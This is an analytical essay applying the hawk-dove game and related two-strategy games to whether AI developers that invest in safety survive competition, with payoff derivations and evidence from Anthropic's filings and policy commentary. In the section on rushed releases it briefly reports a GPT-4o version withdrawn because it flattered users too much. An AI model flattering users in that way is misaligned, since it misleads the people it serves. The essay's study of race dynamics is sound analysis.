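# The hawk-dove game as a model of whether cautious AI developers survive competition

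## The hawk-dove game and its stable mix

The hawk-dove game is a model of conflict from evolutionary game theory, the mathematical study of which behaviors spread through a population when the success of each depends on how common the others are. Two contestants want the same prize, and each either fights for it or gives way. Biologists built the model in the 1970s to explain why animals of the same species rarely fight to the death. Its main result is that when a fight does more harm than the prize is worth, fighters and yielders settle into a stable mix in which neither drives the other out.

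That result bears on whether competition removes AI developers who invest in safety or lets them persist beside rivals who do not. A cautious developer here is one that spends time or resources on safety at some cost in speed, and a reckless one gives up safety work to go faster. Both words describe strategies, so a reckless developer may still have excellent motives. Many commentators on the industry assume that caution loses. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, warned in its safety policy of February 2026 that if one developer paused to add protections while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, was harsher in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026), saying that all of the AI labs "succumb to the incentives".

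Recklessness may work well for a developer while few rivals are reckless and badly once many are, but both remarks treat the incentive to be reckless as fixed. The hawk-dove game is the simplest model in which the incentive varies this way.

### From animal fights to a table of payoffs

In many snake species, rival males wrestle without using their fangs. The Arabian oryx's horns point so far backwards that two males must kneel to fight with them. In *The Logic of Animal Conflict* (1973), John Maynard Smith and George Price collected such cases and asked why natural selection had not produced deadlier fighters. The accepted answer was that unrestrained fighting would harm the species. Maynard Smith and Price doubted that selection between groups could explain this restraint alone, so they looked for a reason why it would also benefit the individual animal.

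They ran the contest on a computer. Five strategies met in every combination, 2,000 contests for each pairing, with 60 points for a win, −100 for a serious injury and smaller amounts for scratches and for time saved. A "Hawk" always used its dangerous weapons and stopped only when it was badly hurt or its opponent retreated. A "Mouse" never used them and fled at the first dangerous move against it. In a population made up almost entirely of Hawks, a Hawk averaged −19.5 points a contest and a Mouse +19.5, so Mice would spread. Among Mice the advantage ran the other way, with 80 points for a Hawk and 29 for a Mouse. Neither could keep the other out. (A strategy that answered attack with attack did better than both, but strategies that respond to the opponent make a different game.)

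The same paper introduced the idea of an evolutionarily stable strategy, one that rare alternatives cannot displace. Write E(X, Y) for the average payoff to a contestant playing X against one playing Y. Strategy I is evolutionarily stable if, for every alternative J, one of these holds:

- E(I, I) > E(J, I), or
- E(I, I) = E(J, I) and E(I, J) > E(J, J).

Maynard Smith (1974) set out the reasoning in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*. When nearly everyone plays I, a newcomer playing J meets I almost every time, so the newcomer does worse if the first line holds. If I and J do equally well against I, the rare meetings with J decide the outcome, and I must do better in those. A strategy is stable only relative to the alternatives considered, so one that resists four rivals may still lose to a fifth that was left out of the analysis.

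The version that most people now learn has only two strategies and two numbers, and it comes from Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*. V is the value of winning the prize. C is the cost of a clash, the loss that the defeated side suffers when two hawks meet. (Maynard Smith and the zoologist G. A. Parker wrote D for this cost; C is now the usual letter.) The payoffs go to the contestant named at the left:

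| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | (V − C)/2 | V |
| **Dove** | 0 | V/2 |

Two hawks fight until one is hurt. Each is equally likely to win the prize, V, or lose C through injury, so each averages (V − C)/2. When a hawk meets a dove, the dove retreats unhurt and the hawk takes the whole prize. Two doves either split the prize or have an even chance of winning it, without injury, so each averages V/2.

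The retreating dove's payoff of zero is a baseline for measuring the other payoffs. Maynard Smith and Parker cared only about differences between payoffs, and an animal that gives up one territory can look for another. But an AI developer that yields may lose something simply because its rival won, so the payoffs need a separate term for that loss.

Political scientists and economists call the same game "chicken". Two drivers head towards each other on a narrow road. Each driver's best outcome is to drive straight on while the other swerves, followed by both swerving, then being the only one to swerve, and last a crash. Driving straight on corresponds to playing hawk and swerving to playing dove, and the outcomes rank in the same order. In the AI case, the hawk is the reckless developer and the dove is the cautious one.

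### Deriving the share of hawks

Take a large population in which contestants meet at random, and let p be the share of hawks. A hawk meets another hawk with probability p and a dove with probability 1 − p, so its average payoff is

p(V − C)/2 + (1 − p)V.

A dove gets nothing from hawks and V/2 from doves, which averages to

(1 − p)V/2.

Subtract the second from the first and the hawk's advantage comes to

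(V − pC)/2.

This advantage is largest, at V/2, when hawks are very rare. It shrinks steadily as hawks become more common, because they meet each other more often. If C is greater than V, the advantage reaches zero when p = V/C, and beyond that point doves do better. If C is no greater than V, hawks do better at every share below 100%, so the population ends up all hawks.

So the stable share of hawks is V/C when a clash costs more than the prize is worth, and 100% otherwise. Maynard Smith and Parker reached it by a slightly different road. They looked for a probability of fighting at which fighting and yielding do equally well, found V/C, and then checked that the result was stable. The check is short. Let strategy I fight with probability V/C and a rival strategy J with some other probability q. Every strategy earns the same against I, so the first condition for stability ends in a tie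 and the second has to decide. The difference E(I, J) − E(J, J) simplifies to

C(V/C − q)²/2,

and a square is positive whenever q differs from V/C. An over-aggressive J suffers more from meeting its own kind than I does from meeting it, and an over-timid J leaves prizes on the table that I picks up.

### Why the mix restores itself

Stability against rare newcomers does not yet describe how a population moves. For that, evolutionary game theorists use the replicator equation, in which a strategy's share grows at a rate equal to the gap between its payoff and the population's average. With two strategies this comes to the hawk share, times the dove share, times the hawk's advantage, which is the form that Yao, Xu and Cooney (2026), in *Pattern Formation in Agent-Based and PDE Models for Evolutionary Games*, use for hawks and doves that also move about in space. For the V and C payoffs it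 reads

dp/dt = p(1 − p)(V − pC)/2.

The factor p(1 − p) is zero when the population is all hawks or all doves, because a strategy that nobody plays cannot spread. In a mixed population, the sign of V − pC determines whether the hawks' share p rises or falls. It rises when p is below V/C, because hawks then earn more than doves, and falls when p is above V/C, because they earn less.

If V = 4 and C = 10, the stable share of hawks is 40%. If hawks fall to 20%, a hawk averages 0.2 × (−3) + 0.8 × 4 = 2.6 and a dove averages 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, so the share of hawks rises. If hawks rise to 60%, a hawk averages −0.2 and a dove 0.8, so the share of hawks falls. At 40%, both average 1.2.

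The mix's recovery speed also depends on V and C. Differentiating the right-hand side of the equation at p = V/C shows that a small disturbance dies away at the rate V(C − V)/(2C). With V = 4 and C = 10, that rate is 1.2, and half the disturbance is gone after about 0.6 units of time. With C = 4.1, the rate is below 0.05, and the same recovery takes about 25 times as long. The model doesn't specify how long a unit of time is in an industry. If recovery took decades, it would do little to help a cautious company that is losing money this year.

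In biology the equation describes reproduction. For companies the nearest equivalents are imitation, investment and entry. Companies whose strategies do well attract capital and copiers, and those whose strategies do badly lose staff or close. The analogy is looser than it sounds. Maynard Smith pointed out that applying game theory to people requires putting money, injury and death on one numerical scale, whereas for animals the scale is the number of surviving offspring. For AI developers the payoffs have to represent whatever makes a strategy spread, which may be revenue, talent or the favour of investors, and these do not always increase together.

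A second difficulty is that the equation assumes the game is the only reason one strategy grows faster than another. Tarnita and Traulsen (2025) stress this assumption in *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory or "When not to think cooperation"*. Without it, the predictions can change completely. In their example, the payoffs imply that cooperators should die out, but cooperators survive alongside cheats as long as their growth rate apart from the game is more than 25% higher than the cheats'.

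Yeast is a real example of a stable mix. Some cells make an enzyme that turns sucrose into glucose, but 99% of the glucose diffuses away to neighbours that don't make the enzyme. In laboratory experiments, the producers coexist with the non-producers rather than vanishing, as that loss would suggest, largely because the 1% they keep gives them an advantage when they are rare.

A cautious AI developer with a steady income from another business could survive a game whose payoffs should eliminate it, and a reckless one with a patient backer could push its share well above V/C. Tarnita and Traulsen do concede that the replicator equation may suit human social behaviour as well as any other available tool. V/C is best taken as the answer for developers who differ only in how much they spend on safety.

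### What the clashes cost

In the example with V = 4 and C = 10, everybody averages 1.2 at the stable mix, compared with 2 if all were doves. Injuries account for the 0.8 difference.

To see this in general, note that somebody wins the prize in every contest, so before injuries the average is always V/2. Only a meeting of two hawks destroys anything. Such meetings make up a fraction p² of all contests, and each costs one of the two contestants C, or C/2 a head. The population's mean payoff is therefore V/2 − p²C/2, an expression that also appears in *Modelling the dynamics of traits involved in fighting-predators–prey system*, where the contestants are animals defending a resource. Put p = V/C into it and the mean loss to fighting becomes

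V²/(2C).

C is in the denominator, so the loss falls as clashes become more damaging. Doubling C halves the share of hawks, which cuts the frequency of clashes to a quarter. Each clash does twice the damage, so the total damage halves. The table keeps V at 4 and varies C.

| Cost of a clash, C | Share of hawks | Contests that become clashes | Mean payoff | Mean loss to fighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
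| 2 | 100% | 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 80% | 64% | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 40% | 16% | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 20 | 20% | 4% | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| 40 | 10% | 1% | 1.8 | 0.2 |

The first two rows show the opposite trend from the rest. While the cost of a clash, C, is below the value of the prize, V, everyone fights, so raising C only lowers everyone's average payoff. The loss is greatest at C = V, where fighting cancels out the entire value of the prize. Raising C helps the population only once it is high enough to make some contestants yield.

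These figures also depend on how doves treat one another. In lecture notes from the University of Helsinki (2011), two doves compete by display, each trying to outlast the other, and on average their effort uses up the full value of the prize. A dove then gets an average of 0 from meeting another dove, instead of V/2. The stable share of hawks rises to 2V/(V + C), which for V = 4 and C = 10 is 57% instead of 40%, and clashes rise from 16% of contests to 33%. Doves now average 0 against everyone, and hawks earn the same as doves in the stable mix, so the whole population averages 0. For AI developers, this means that the stable share of reckless firms depends partly on how much cautious firms waste in competing with each other.

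According to the notes, real animals fight less often than either version predicts because most real contestants differ in some way that both can see, such as which of them got there first. The basic model treats all contestants as alike.

### Fixed types and randomisers

A population with 40% hawks can take two quite different forms. Forty animals in a hundred may always fight while sixty never do. Or all hundred may be the same, each fighting in four contests out of ten, at random. Maynard Smith recognised both as stable populations, and with two strategies the arithmetic does not separate them, because any contestant faces a 40% chance of a fight in either case. (With three or more strategies it can. Maynard Smith and Parker warned that the conditions for a stable strategy then no longer guarantee that a population of fixed types will be stable too.)

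The difference matters a great deal for whether cautious developers survive. If the types are fixed, six developers in ten are cautious year after year, and competition does not eliminate them. If every developer randomises, none is cautious in the ordinary sense. Each one cuts its safety work in four races out of ten, and some caution survives across the industry as a whole. Only the first arrangement includes companies that are always careful. V and C are the same in both, so only a record of what individual companies do over time could show which arrangement holds.

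Even when each company's type is fixed, individual cautious companies can fail and be replaced by new cautious ones while their share stays at 60%. Cautious developers survive because, in the stable mix, they earn as much on average as reckless ones. Avoiding clashes makes up for the prizes they give away, so they make no sacrifice overall and need no reward for good behaviour.

### Four payoffs and four games

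V and C are convenient but narrow. The general version gives each of the four outcomes its own letter, from the point of view of one developer:

- R, when both developers are cautious
- S, when it alone is cautious
- T, when it alone is reckless
- P, when both are reckless

The letters R, S, T and P come from the older literature on cooperation, where they stand for reward, sucker's payoff, temptation and punishment. The V and C game is the special case R = V/2, S = 0, T = V and P = (V − C)/2.

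With p as the reckless share, the advantage of being reckless is now

(1 − p)(T − R) − p(S − P).

Only two differences matter: T − R, the gain from recklessness against a cautious rival, and S − P, the gain from caution against a reckless one. Each can be positive or negative, which makes four cases. Tarnita and Traulsen sort two-strategy games by the same two signs.

| | S above P: against a reckless rival, caution pays | P above S: against a reckless rival, recklessness pays |
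|---|---|---|
| **T above R: against a cautious rival, recklessness pays** | Hawk-dove game: a stable mix | Prisoner's dilemma, provided R is above P: all reckless |
| **R above T: against a cautious rival, caution pays** | Harmony: all cautious | Coordination game: all cautious and all reckless are both stable |

A stable mix needs both inequalities in the top left cell, T above R and S above P. Setting the advantage to zero gives the reckless share:

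(T − R) / ((T − R) + (S − P)).

The mathematician John Haigh proved an equivalent formula in an appendix to Maynard Smith's 1974 paper. He also showed that, trivial cases aside, a game with two strategies always has a stable strategy, while a game with three may have none. With the V and C payoffs, the formula reduces to V/C. It can also be applied to the computer contests of 1973, though Maynard Smith and Price did not do this calculation. For Hawk and Mouse, T − R is 80 − 29 = 51 and S − P is 19.5 + 19.5 = 39. If these were the only two strategies, the population would settle at 51/90, or about 57% Hawks.

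The cell to the right of the hawk-dove game holds the prisoner's dilemma, in which recklessness pays whatever the rival does, though both sides would prefer mutual caution. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, complains that public debate takes this structure for granted, and illustrates it with nuclear weapons. Building them costs 1, and a country that builds alone takes 2 from the other. That makes R = 0, T = 1, S = −2 and P = −1. Each country does better by building, whether or not the other builds, and both end up at −1 when they could have had 0. The V and C game turns into a prisoner's dilemma as soon as V exceeds C. (If P were above R, the developers would actually prefer to race each other, and there would be no dilemma, only a race.)

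The coordination game is diagonally opposite the hawk-dove game. Each side does best by matching the other, so a population of all cautious developers and a population of all reckless ones are both stable. The post's example is a nuclear strike. If both countries refrain, each gets 0. A country that strikes first still suffers retaliation and gets −2, while a country that is struck without striking gets −5. If both strike, each gets −4. A country therefore does better to refrain if the other refrains (0 rather than −2) and to strike if the other strikes (−4 rather than −5). A coordination game in which both sides prefer mutual caution to mutual recklessness, as they do here, is usually called a stag hunt.

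In a coordination game, the formula for the share gives a tipping point instead of a stable mix. For the nuclear strike, the tipping point is two thirds. A population with a smaller share of strikers moves to none, and one with a larger share moves to all. Any disturbance moves the population away from a mix of this kind, and the mix in the middle range of risk in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) is unstable in the same way. A balance between cautious and reckless developers in a model of AI competition is therefore not enough to show that they can coexist. Showing that also requires checking which way the population moves on either side of the balance.

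In the V and C version, T − R equals V/2, which is always positive, so it can produce only the two games in the top row. Describing an AI race with V and C alone therefore assumes that a developer does better by being reckless against a cautious rival, which rules out the coordination game. The four-letter version leaves open whether that assumption is right for AI, which is a factual question.

*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of AI safety test scenarios for language models, treats races for capability as a prisoner's dilemma, brinkmanship as chicken (the hawk-dove game) and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. In one scenario, about autonomous weapons, the decision-maker's worst case "by far" is to accept limits while the other side quietly accelerates. That makes S the lowest payoff, as in a prisoner's dilemma. In a hawk-dove game the lowest payoff is P, which both sides get when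 neither holds back. A quick first test for any AI race is therefore whether a developer would be worse off losing to a reckless rival or being reckless alongside it. If losing is worse, no stable mix of the hawk-dove kind is possible.

### Matching and opposite responses

The same two inequalities determine a developer's best reply when it can see what its rival is doing. In a coordination game, the best reply is to do the same as the rival. In a hawk-dove game, it is to do the opposite, being cautious against a reckless rival and reckless against a cautious one. In the prisoner's dilemma, recklessness is the best reply whatever the rival does, and in the harmony game, caution is.

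If AI companies are playing a hawk-dove game, a company that becomes more careful makes recklessness more attractive to the others, so caution would not spread by example. A company that cuts corners would also give the others a reason to slow down.

The choice of game also affects what counts as evidence. Both the coordination game and the prisoner's dilemma predict that a developer will drop a safety commitment after a rival drops one. The hawk-dove game predicts that the developer will become more careful, so seeing it follow its rival is evidence against that game. To distinguish between the other two, one would need to see how the same developer behaves when its rivals are cautious, and such moments may be hard to find in a fast race.

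## Setting the prize and the costs for an AI developer

Suppose two AI companies sell below cost to win the same customers, until one gives up. The loser has lost both the customers and the money it spent competing for them. Had it stayed out of the price war, it would have lost only the customers. "The cost of losing" could mean either loss, and the two have opposite effects on how many developers end up reckless.

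The money a developer burns in a clash counts toward C, the cost of a clash, because a developer that yields does not spend it. Lost customers count toward L, the cost of defeat, which a defeated developer bears whether it fought or yielded. A high C is therefore a reason to yield, but a high L is a reason to fight, because yielding brings on that loss.

In *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests*, Grafen (1987) made the same separation for animals. He measured the cost of losing a fight by comparing an animal that fights and loses with one that retreats, so C excludes anything that both of them lose.

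### Adding the cost of defeat

In the basic game a retreating dove gets 0. Let it get −L instead, and let every other defeated contestant lose L as well. Two cautious developers still compete for the prize, only without a clash, so one of them wins V and the other loses L. The payoffs become:

| | Against a reckless rival | Against a cautious rival |
|---|---|---|
| **Reckless** | (V − L − C)/2 | V |
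| **Cautious** | −L | (V − L)/2 |

The gain from recklessness against a cautious rival is

T − R = V − (V − L)/2 = (V + L)/2,

and the gain from caution against a reckless rival is

S − P = −L − (V − L − C)/2 = (C − V − L)/2.

The two add up to C/2, so the formula for the stable share of reckless developers gives

(V + L)/C.

If a developer also suffers a loss, L, when a rival wins, cautious and reckless developers coexist only if the damage from a clash, C, exceeds the prize, V, plus L, rather than V alone. With V = 4 and C = 10, raising L from zero to 3 increases the reckless share from 40% to 70% and the share of contests that end in a clash from 16% to 49%. At L = 6, every developer is reckless. Fear of a rival's victory therefore makes coexistence harder, even though a clash is as damaging as before.

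This extension is not in the biologists' papers, but it uses a principle Grafen spelled out, that adding the same amount to every payoff leaves the game unchanged. Adding L to all four cells above gives the original table with V + L in place of V. Maynard Smith and Parker likewise treated having more to gain by winning as equivalent to having more to lose by accepting defeat. Their example was a territory owner that has explored its ground and built a nest, and so loses more by leaving than an intruder would.

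The table assumes that a cautious developer minds losing to a cautious rival as much as losing to a reckless one. Some developers may mind losing only to a reckless rival. In that case two cautious developers average V/2 each, and the reckless share becomes V/(C − L). With L = 3, that share is 57% instead of 70%. With L = 6, it is still 100%, because in both versions cautious and reckless developers coexist only if C is greater than V + L.

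A large L can also shrink C. Grafen considered species in which only territory holders breed and vacant territories are rare. An animal that retreats has almost no chance of offspring, so it loses little more by dying in a fight, and C falls towards zero. He called this the "desperado effect". Bankruptcy can similarly reduce C for a company. Let W be everything that the company's owners could lose. A developer that loses a clash loses both L and C, so C can be at most W − L, and a mix needs W to exceed V + 2L. With V = 4 and W = 10, the mix disappears once L reaches 3, instead of 6 if C stayed at 10.

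That limit is tighter for some companies than for others. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) judged that many AI startups might be unable to pay a sudden $20 billion liability, while the largest technology companies almost certainly could. Anthropic has since joined the richer group. It has $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which analyzes the prospectus Anthropic published in October 2026 before selling shares. But Anthropic warned investors that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*). Once an accident is large enough to bankrupt a company, the prospect of a larger one does not deter its owners any further.

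### Costs that do not depend on the rival

Cutting safety work may lead to lawsuits and a bad reputation even when every rival is careful. These consequences alone cannot explain why some developers stay cautious while others do not.

Let k be a cost that a reckless developer pays whatever its rival does, and suppose there is no clash cost, so that C = 0. Then T falls to V − k and P becomes (V − L)/2 − k, while R and S stay as they were. The two gains are now

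T − R = (V + L)/2 − k

and

S − P = k − (V + L)/2.

A hawk-dove mix requires recklessness to do better against a cautious rival and caution to do better against a reckless one. Here, one advantage is the negative of the other, so they can't both be positive. If the cost k is below (V + L)/2, recklessness is the better choice against any rival, and if k is above it, caution is. With V = 4 and L = 0, the change comes at k = 2, so a cost of 1.9 leaves every developer reckless and a cost of 2.1 makes every developer cautious. Nothing in these payoffs makes recklessness less attractive as it becomes more common.

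A private cost does help once there is also a clash cost. Repeating the calculation with both gives a reckless share of

(V + L − 2k)/C,

as long as this lies between 0 and 1. Take V = 4, L = 6 and C = 10, where everyone was reckless. A private cost of 1 brings the share down to 80%. The values of k that produce a mix cover a range of width C/2, so the smaller the clash cost, the more exactly a private cost would have to hit the right level.

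Caution can also have private costs, which raise the share of reckless developers. With V = 4, C = 10 and L = 0, a cost of 1 to every cautious developer raises that share from 40% to 60%. Anthropic's dispute with the American government is a recent example. In February 2026, as Nolan reported, President Trump said that he had ordered federal agencies to drop the company's products. Anthropic had refused to allow some legal uses, including domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War also designated the company a national security risk. Anthropic would have avoided this cost by giving up its limits, whether or not its rivals had any.

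Investors and politicians may add to a cautious developer's costs. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might discount Anthropic's shares because it is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. Anthropic also warned of "political backlash" over its stance on safety, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*.

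### What the prize is worth

Nobody has measured V, L or C for an AI company, and the numbers used so far are only illustrations. Public evidence can still show what each variable includes and roughly how it is changing.

Revenue is the most visible part of the prize. Anthropic's annualised revenue reached $47 billion in May 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Investors are paying for much more than current sales. In 2025 Trout put OpenAI's valuation at about 75 times its last annual revenue and the valuation of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, at about 800 times. By September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares at valuations above a trillion dollars, according to Connor Martin's *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations.

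A developer's valuation is much larger than its stake in any one race, because the valuation includes profits the company would earn even after losing. If a developer would be worth $1,000 billion after winning and $700 billion after losing, its stake is $300 billion, which corresponds to V + L. The split between gain and loss depends on the starting point, but an analyst does not need to know it because the reckless share depends only on the sum.

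The stake also depends on how long a lead lasts. Grafen pointed out that winning a territory is worth more when the winner is likely to keep it. He contrasted this with the speckled wood butterfly, which occupies patches of sunlight on the forest floor. A patch may be gone two hours later, and new ones keep appearing, so losing one matters little.

Recent leads in AI seem short-lived. In June 2026, Fortune described Anthropic as an upstart that seemed to have overtaken OpenAI within half a decade. By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic struggled against OpenAI in the following quarter and its growth slowed sharply. If rivals can overturn a first-mover advantage in a few months, the value of the prize, V, is only modest.

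That could change if AI systems begin to improve themselves, since a small lead might then grow until nobody could catch up. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as making such self-improvement the core of Anthropic's business plan and warning that the company will lose to its rivals without it. If developers come to believe the next race is the last, V and L both rise, and a mix of hawks and doves that was stable under ordinary product competition can disappear.

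### What a rival's victory costs

For a startup, L can include the loss of its independence. Trout argues that a young AI company that fails to grow as promised may lose its backers and then have to close or be sold. Yielding doesn't protect a startup from this, because a company that holds back for safety can miss its growth targets as easily as one that fights and fails. A large company with other profitable products faces less of this risk. L can therefore be high for a startup and low for an established technology company in the same race, although the basic model assigns them the same payoffs.

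For governments, the equivalent is strategic subordination, in which a rival state can dictate terms to them. Opinions differ greatly on how likely that is. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that even a state with massive economic and conventional military advantages from AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. If he is right, nuclear weapons limit how large L can be, but only for the countries that have them.

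Karl Mueller, in the same collection, stresses that leaders act on what they believe AI can do, regardless of what it can actually do. Trout makes a similar point about company heads, many of whom describe advanced AI as a turning point for humanity. A developer that overestimates L therefore has as much reason to race as it would if L were really that large.

This holds when developers choose a strategy by looking ahead. It holds less well when investors and customers do the selecting, as in the replicator equation, where a strategy spreads because of the returns it actually brings. A company that wrongly believes defeat would be fatal may race hard, but the belief does not make its strategy more profitable. An analyst has to decide which process is at work before estimating L.

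### Which costs come from a clash

A clash cost arises only when two reckless developers meet. A cost that a developer would also bear when racing against a cautious rival is a private cost.

Price wars are the clearest candidate for C, the cost of a fight. Both sides lose money in a price war, whereas the table assigns C only to the loser. If each side loses c, the average loss per developer is c instead of C/2, so C equals 2c. A developer that yields avoids the whole loss.

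But developers can leave a price war, which limits its cost. Maynard Smith used the term "war of attrition" for a contest in which both sides keep bearing costs until one gives up. Nalebuff and Riley (1985) restate his result that the costs use up the value of the prize on average, so competing is no better than staying out. In the table above, that makes P equal to S and C equal to V + L, the point at which the reckless share reaches 100%. A price war between evenly matched developers that can quit at any time therefore cannot sustain a mix of reckless and cautious developers by itself. The damage would have to continue after a developer quits.

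Anthropic also showed little sign of a ruinous price war in early 2026. Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026), a Chinese business site's summary of the prospectus, shows computing costs falling from 160% of revenue in 2025 to 48% in the first half of 2026. The company made its first quarterly operating profit in the second quarter.

A developer may still have to pay for computing power after it decides to quit. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments at roughly $800 billion, and Huxiu lists agreements worth about $115 billion with Google and $110 billion with Amazon. C should include only the extra spending that two reckless developers force on each other, for example when they bid up the price of scarce chips. Training similar models at several companies looks wasteful, but a cautious developer needs computing power too, and a contract it has already signed costs the same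 whether it then races or yields. The totals do not show how large the extra spending is.

Rushed releases are harder to place in the hawk-dove game. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, writes in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that outside testers now typically get a few days to a few weeks with a new model, while two years earlier companies sometimes held models back for many months. He thinks competition explains part of the change. One result he cites is a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew because it flattered users too much.

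A failed release can bring legal liability, higher security costs and lost trust among business customers, according to an analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*. A developer that skips tests runs these risks even against a careful rival, so most of the expected harm is a private cost. The clash cost, C, is the extra harm caused by the rival's recklessness. If a reckless company would test for four weeks against a careful rival but only one week against another reckless company, C includes the harm from skipping the other three weeks.

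Some of the harm also falls on companies that did nothing wrong. Anthropic told investors that it could suffer from a serious incident involving any frontier AI, even one that its own models did not cause, as Ortutay (2026) reported in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. If a reckless rival imposes the same expected harm on a developer whether that developer is cautious or reckless, S and P fall by the same amount and the reckless share doesn't change. (A catastrophe that strikes everyone needs separate treatment, because the developer's own choice also affects its probability.)

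Sabotage is a possible clash cost mainly when governments are involved. Mueller discusses cyberattacks, sabotage and assassination as ways a state might try to stop a rival from reaching a decisive AI capability. A developer that yields is a less attractive target, so yielding probably avoids much of this cost. But if attackers strike any reckless developer that pulls ahead, even when its rivals are cautious, the expected damage is a private cost of recklessness. If they strike every winner, including cautious ones, the damage reduces V, the value of winning. Sabotage counts towards C to the extent that a close race between reckless rivals makes an attack more likely or more damaging.

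### Spotting a misfiled cost

An analyst can check each supposed cost by working out which of the four payoffs, R, S, T and P, it lowers, and by how much.

| Cost | Who pays | Does yielding avoid it? | Payoffs it lowers | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losses in a price war | Both reckless developers | Yes | P | C |
| Computing contracts signed before the race | Every developer that signed | No | All four equally | Nowhere, since it cancels out |
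| Harm from a developer's own rushed release | The developer and its users | Yes | T and P | k, plus C for any extra haste |
| Incident at a reckless rival | The whole industry | No | S and P equally | Nowhere, since it cancels out |
| Forced sale after defeat | The defeated developer | No | S in full, R and P by half | L |
| Backlash against safety limits | The cautious developer | No | R and S | A private cost of caution |

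Adding L to C is the most damaging mistake, because it makes L lower the predicted share of reckless developers when L should raise it. Suppose that V = 4, C = 10, and a developer would also lose 3 if its rival took the prize. Adding the 3 to C gives a reckless share of 4/13, or 31%, but the correct figure is 70%. If a model predicts that developers become more careful as they grow more afraid of a rival's victory, it probably contains this mistake. When a price war ends in a company's collapse, it is safest to estimate what the company would have been worth had it yielded at the start, and to include in C only the difference between that and its worth after the collapse.

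A modeller can also mistakenly count the loss from delay twice. Anthropic said it had put off training a new base model for more than a month to strengthen its protection against theft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). If the delay matters only because a faster rival may win, the payoff S already includes it. It needs a separate entry only if the company would also lose something when no rival gets ahead, such as a month's sales of a better product.

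### Three meanings of "driven out"

People who warn that competition will drive out cautious developers may mean that these developers will fail, that they will leave the frontier, or that they will survive but drop their safety policies.

Failure is the cost closest to death in the animal model. It is a real danger for a startup that spends much more than it earns. For the largest independent developers, it looked distant in late 2026. Anthropic, for example, still held most of the $141 billion it had raised, by Mowshowitz's count. But its computing commitments are several times larger than that, so a long fall in revenue could bring failure much closer.

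A company that leaves the frontier stops training the most capable models and sells older or more specialised ones. It may stay profitable and careful for decades. Whether caution has then survived depends on which companies an analyst counts, because the industry still includes this cautious company but has one fewer cautious developer building the most powerful systems.

In the last case the company keeps its staff, customers and place at the frontier but drops its cautious strategy. In the replicator equation, this has the same effect as a bankruptcy followed by the entry of a reckless newcomer, since the cautious share falls by the same amount either way. But the owners lose everything they have invested if the company fails, whereas they may lose almost nothing if it drops a policy, which makes dropping the policy the easiest response to competitive pressure. Brundage observed in 2025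 that the published policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all allowed for relaxing safeguards if others did.

These outcomes can also overlap. Trout expects the buyers of a stalled startup to be willing to pursue growth more aggressively. The company would then survive under its old name, and perhaps with its old models, but without the previous owners' caution.

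## Testing race models with two choices

An accident with an advanced AI system could hurt careful developers as badly as reckless ones. In the hawk-dove table, only the loser of a clash suffers the harm C, so the table has no obvious place for a disaster that harms everyone. Several recent models of the AI race, however, focus on this kind of disaster.

These models give each side two choices, so the two conditions for a stable mix, T above R and S above P, apply to them directly. Most of the models fail the second condition for all parameter values.

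### RAND's race between two countries

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) of RAND, an American policy research organization, model two countries competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). They define AGI as AI that can replace human thought in most economic and military tasks. Each country chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline strategy and an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. Exactly one country reaches AGI first. Although the players are countries rather than companies, the baseline strategy is a form of caution and the accelerated one a form of recklessness.

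The payoffs depend on four numbers:

- A, the payoff to the country that gets AGI first
- B, the smaller payoff to the other country
- x, the probability that a cautious country beats an accelerating one, which is below one half
- c, a cost that both countries pay if either of them accelerates

Two countries that make the same choice have an even chance of being first. The cost c covers misuse, loss of control over the AI and conflict between great powers. Both countries pay it even when the cautious one wins the race. The expected payoffs are:

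R = (A + B)/2

S = xA + (1 − x)B − c

T = (1 − x)A + xB − c

P = (A + B)/2 − c

Now let g = (0.5 − x)(A − B). Accelerating raises a country's chance of being first by 0.5 − x, whether its rival is cautious (from 0.5 to 1 − x) or accelerating (from x to 0.5). Being first is worth A − B more than being second, so g is the average gain from accelerating, before any harm. The two differences become

T − R = g − c

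and

S − P = −g.

The cost c cancels out of the second line because a country whose rival is accelerating incurs it either way. That country does better to accelerate too and improve its chance of winning. Since g is positive, S is always below P, so no stable mix is possible. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if g exceeds c and a coordination game if c exceeds g. These are the two "worlds" that Abraham and colleagues describe.

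For example, if A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.25, then g is 20. If c is 5, both countries accelerate. If c is 30, there is a tipping point at an accelerating share of one third.

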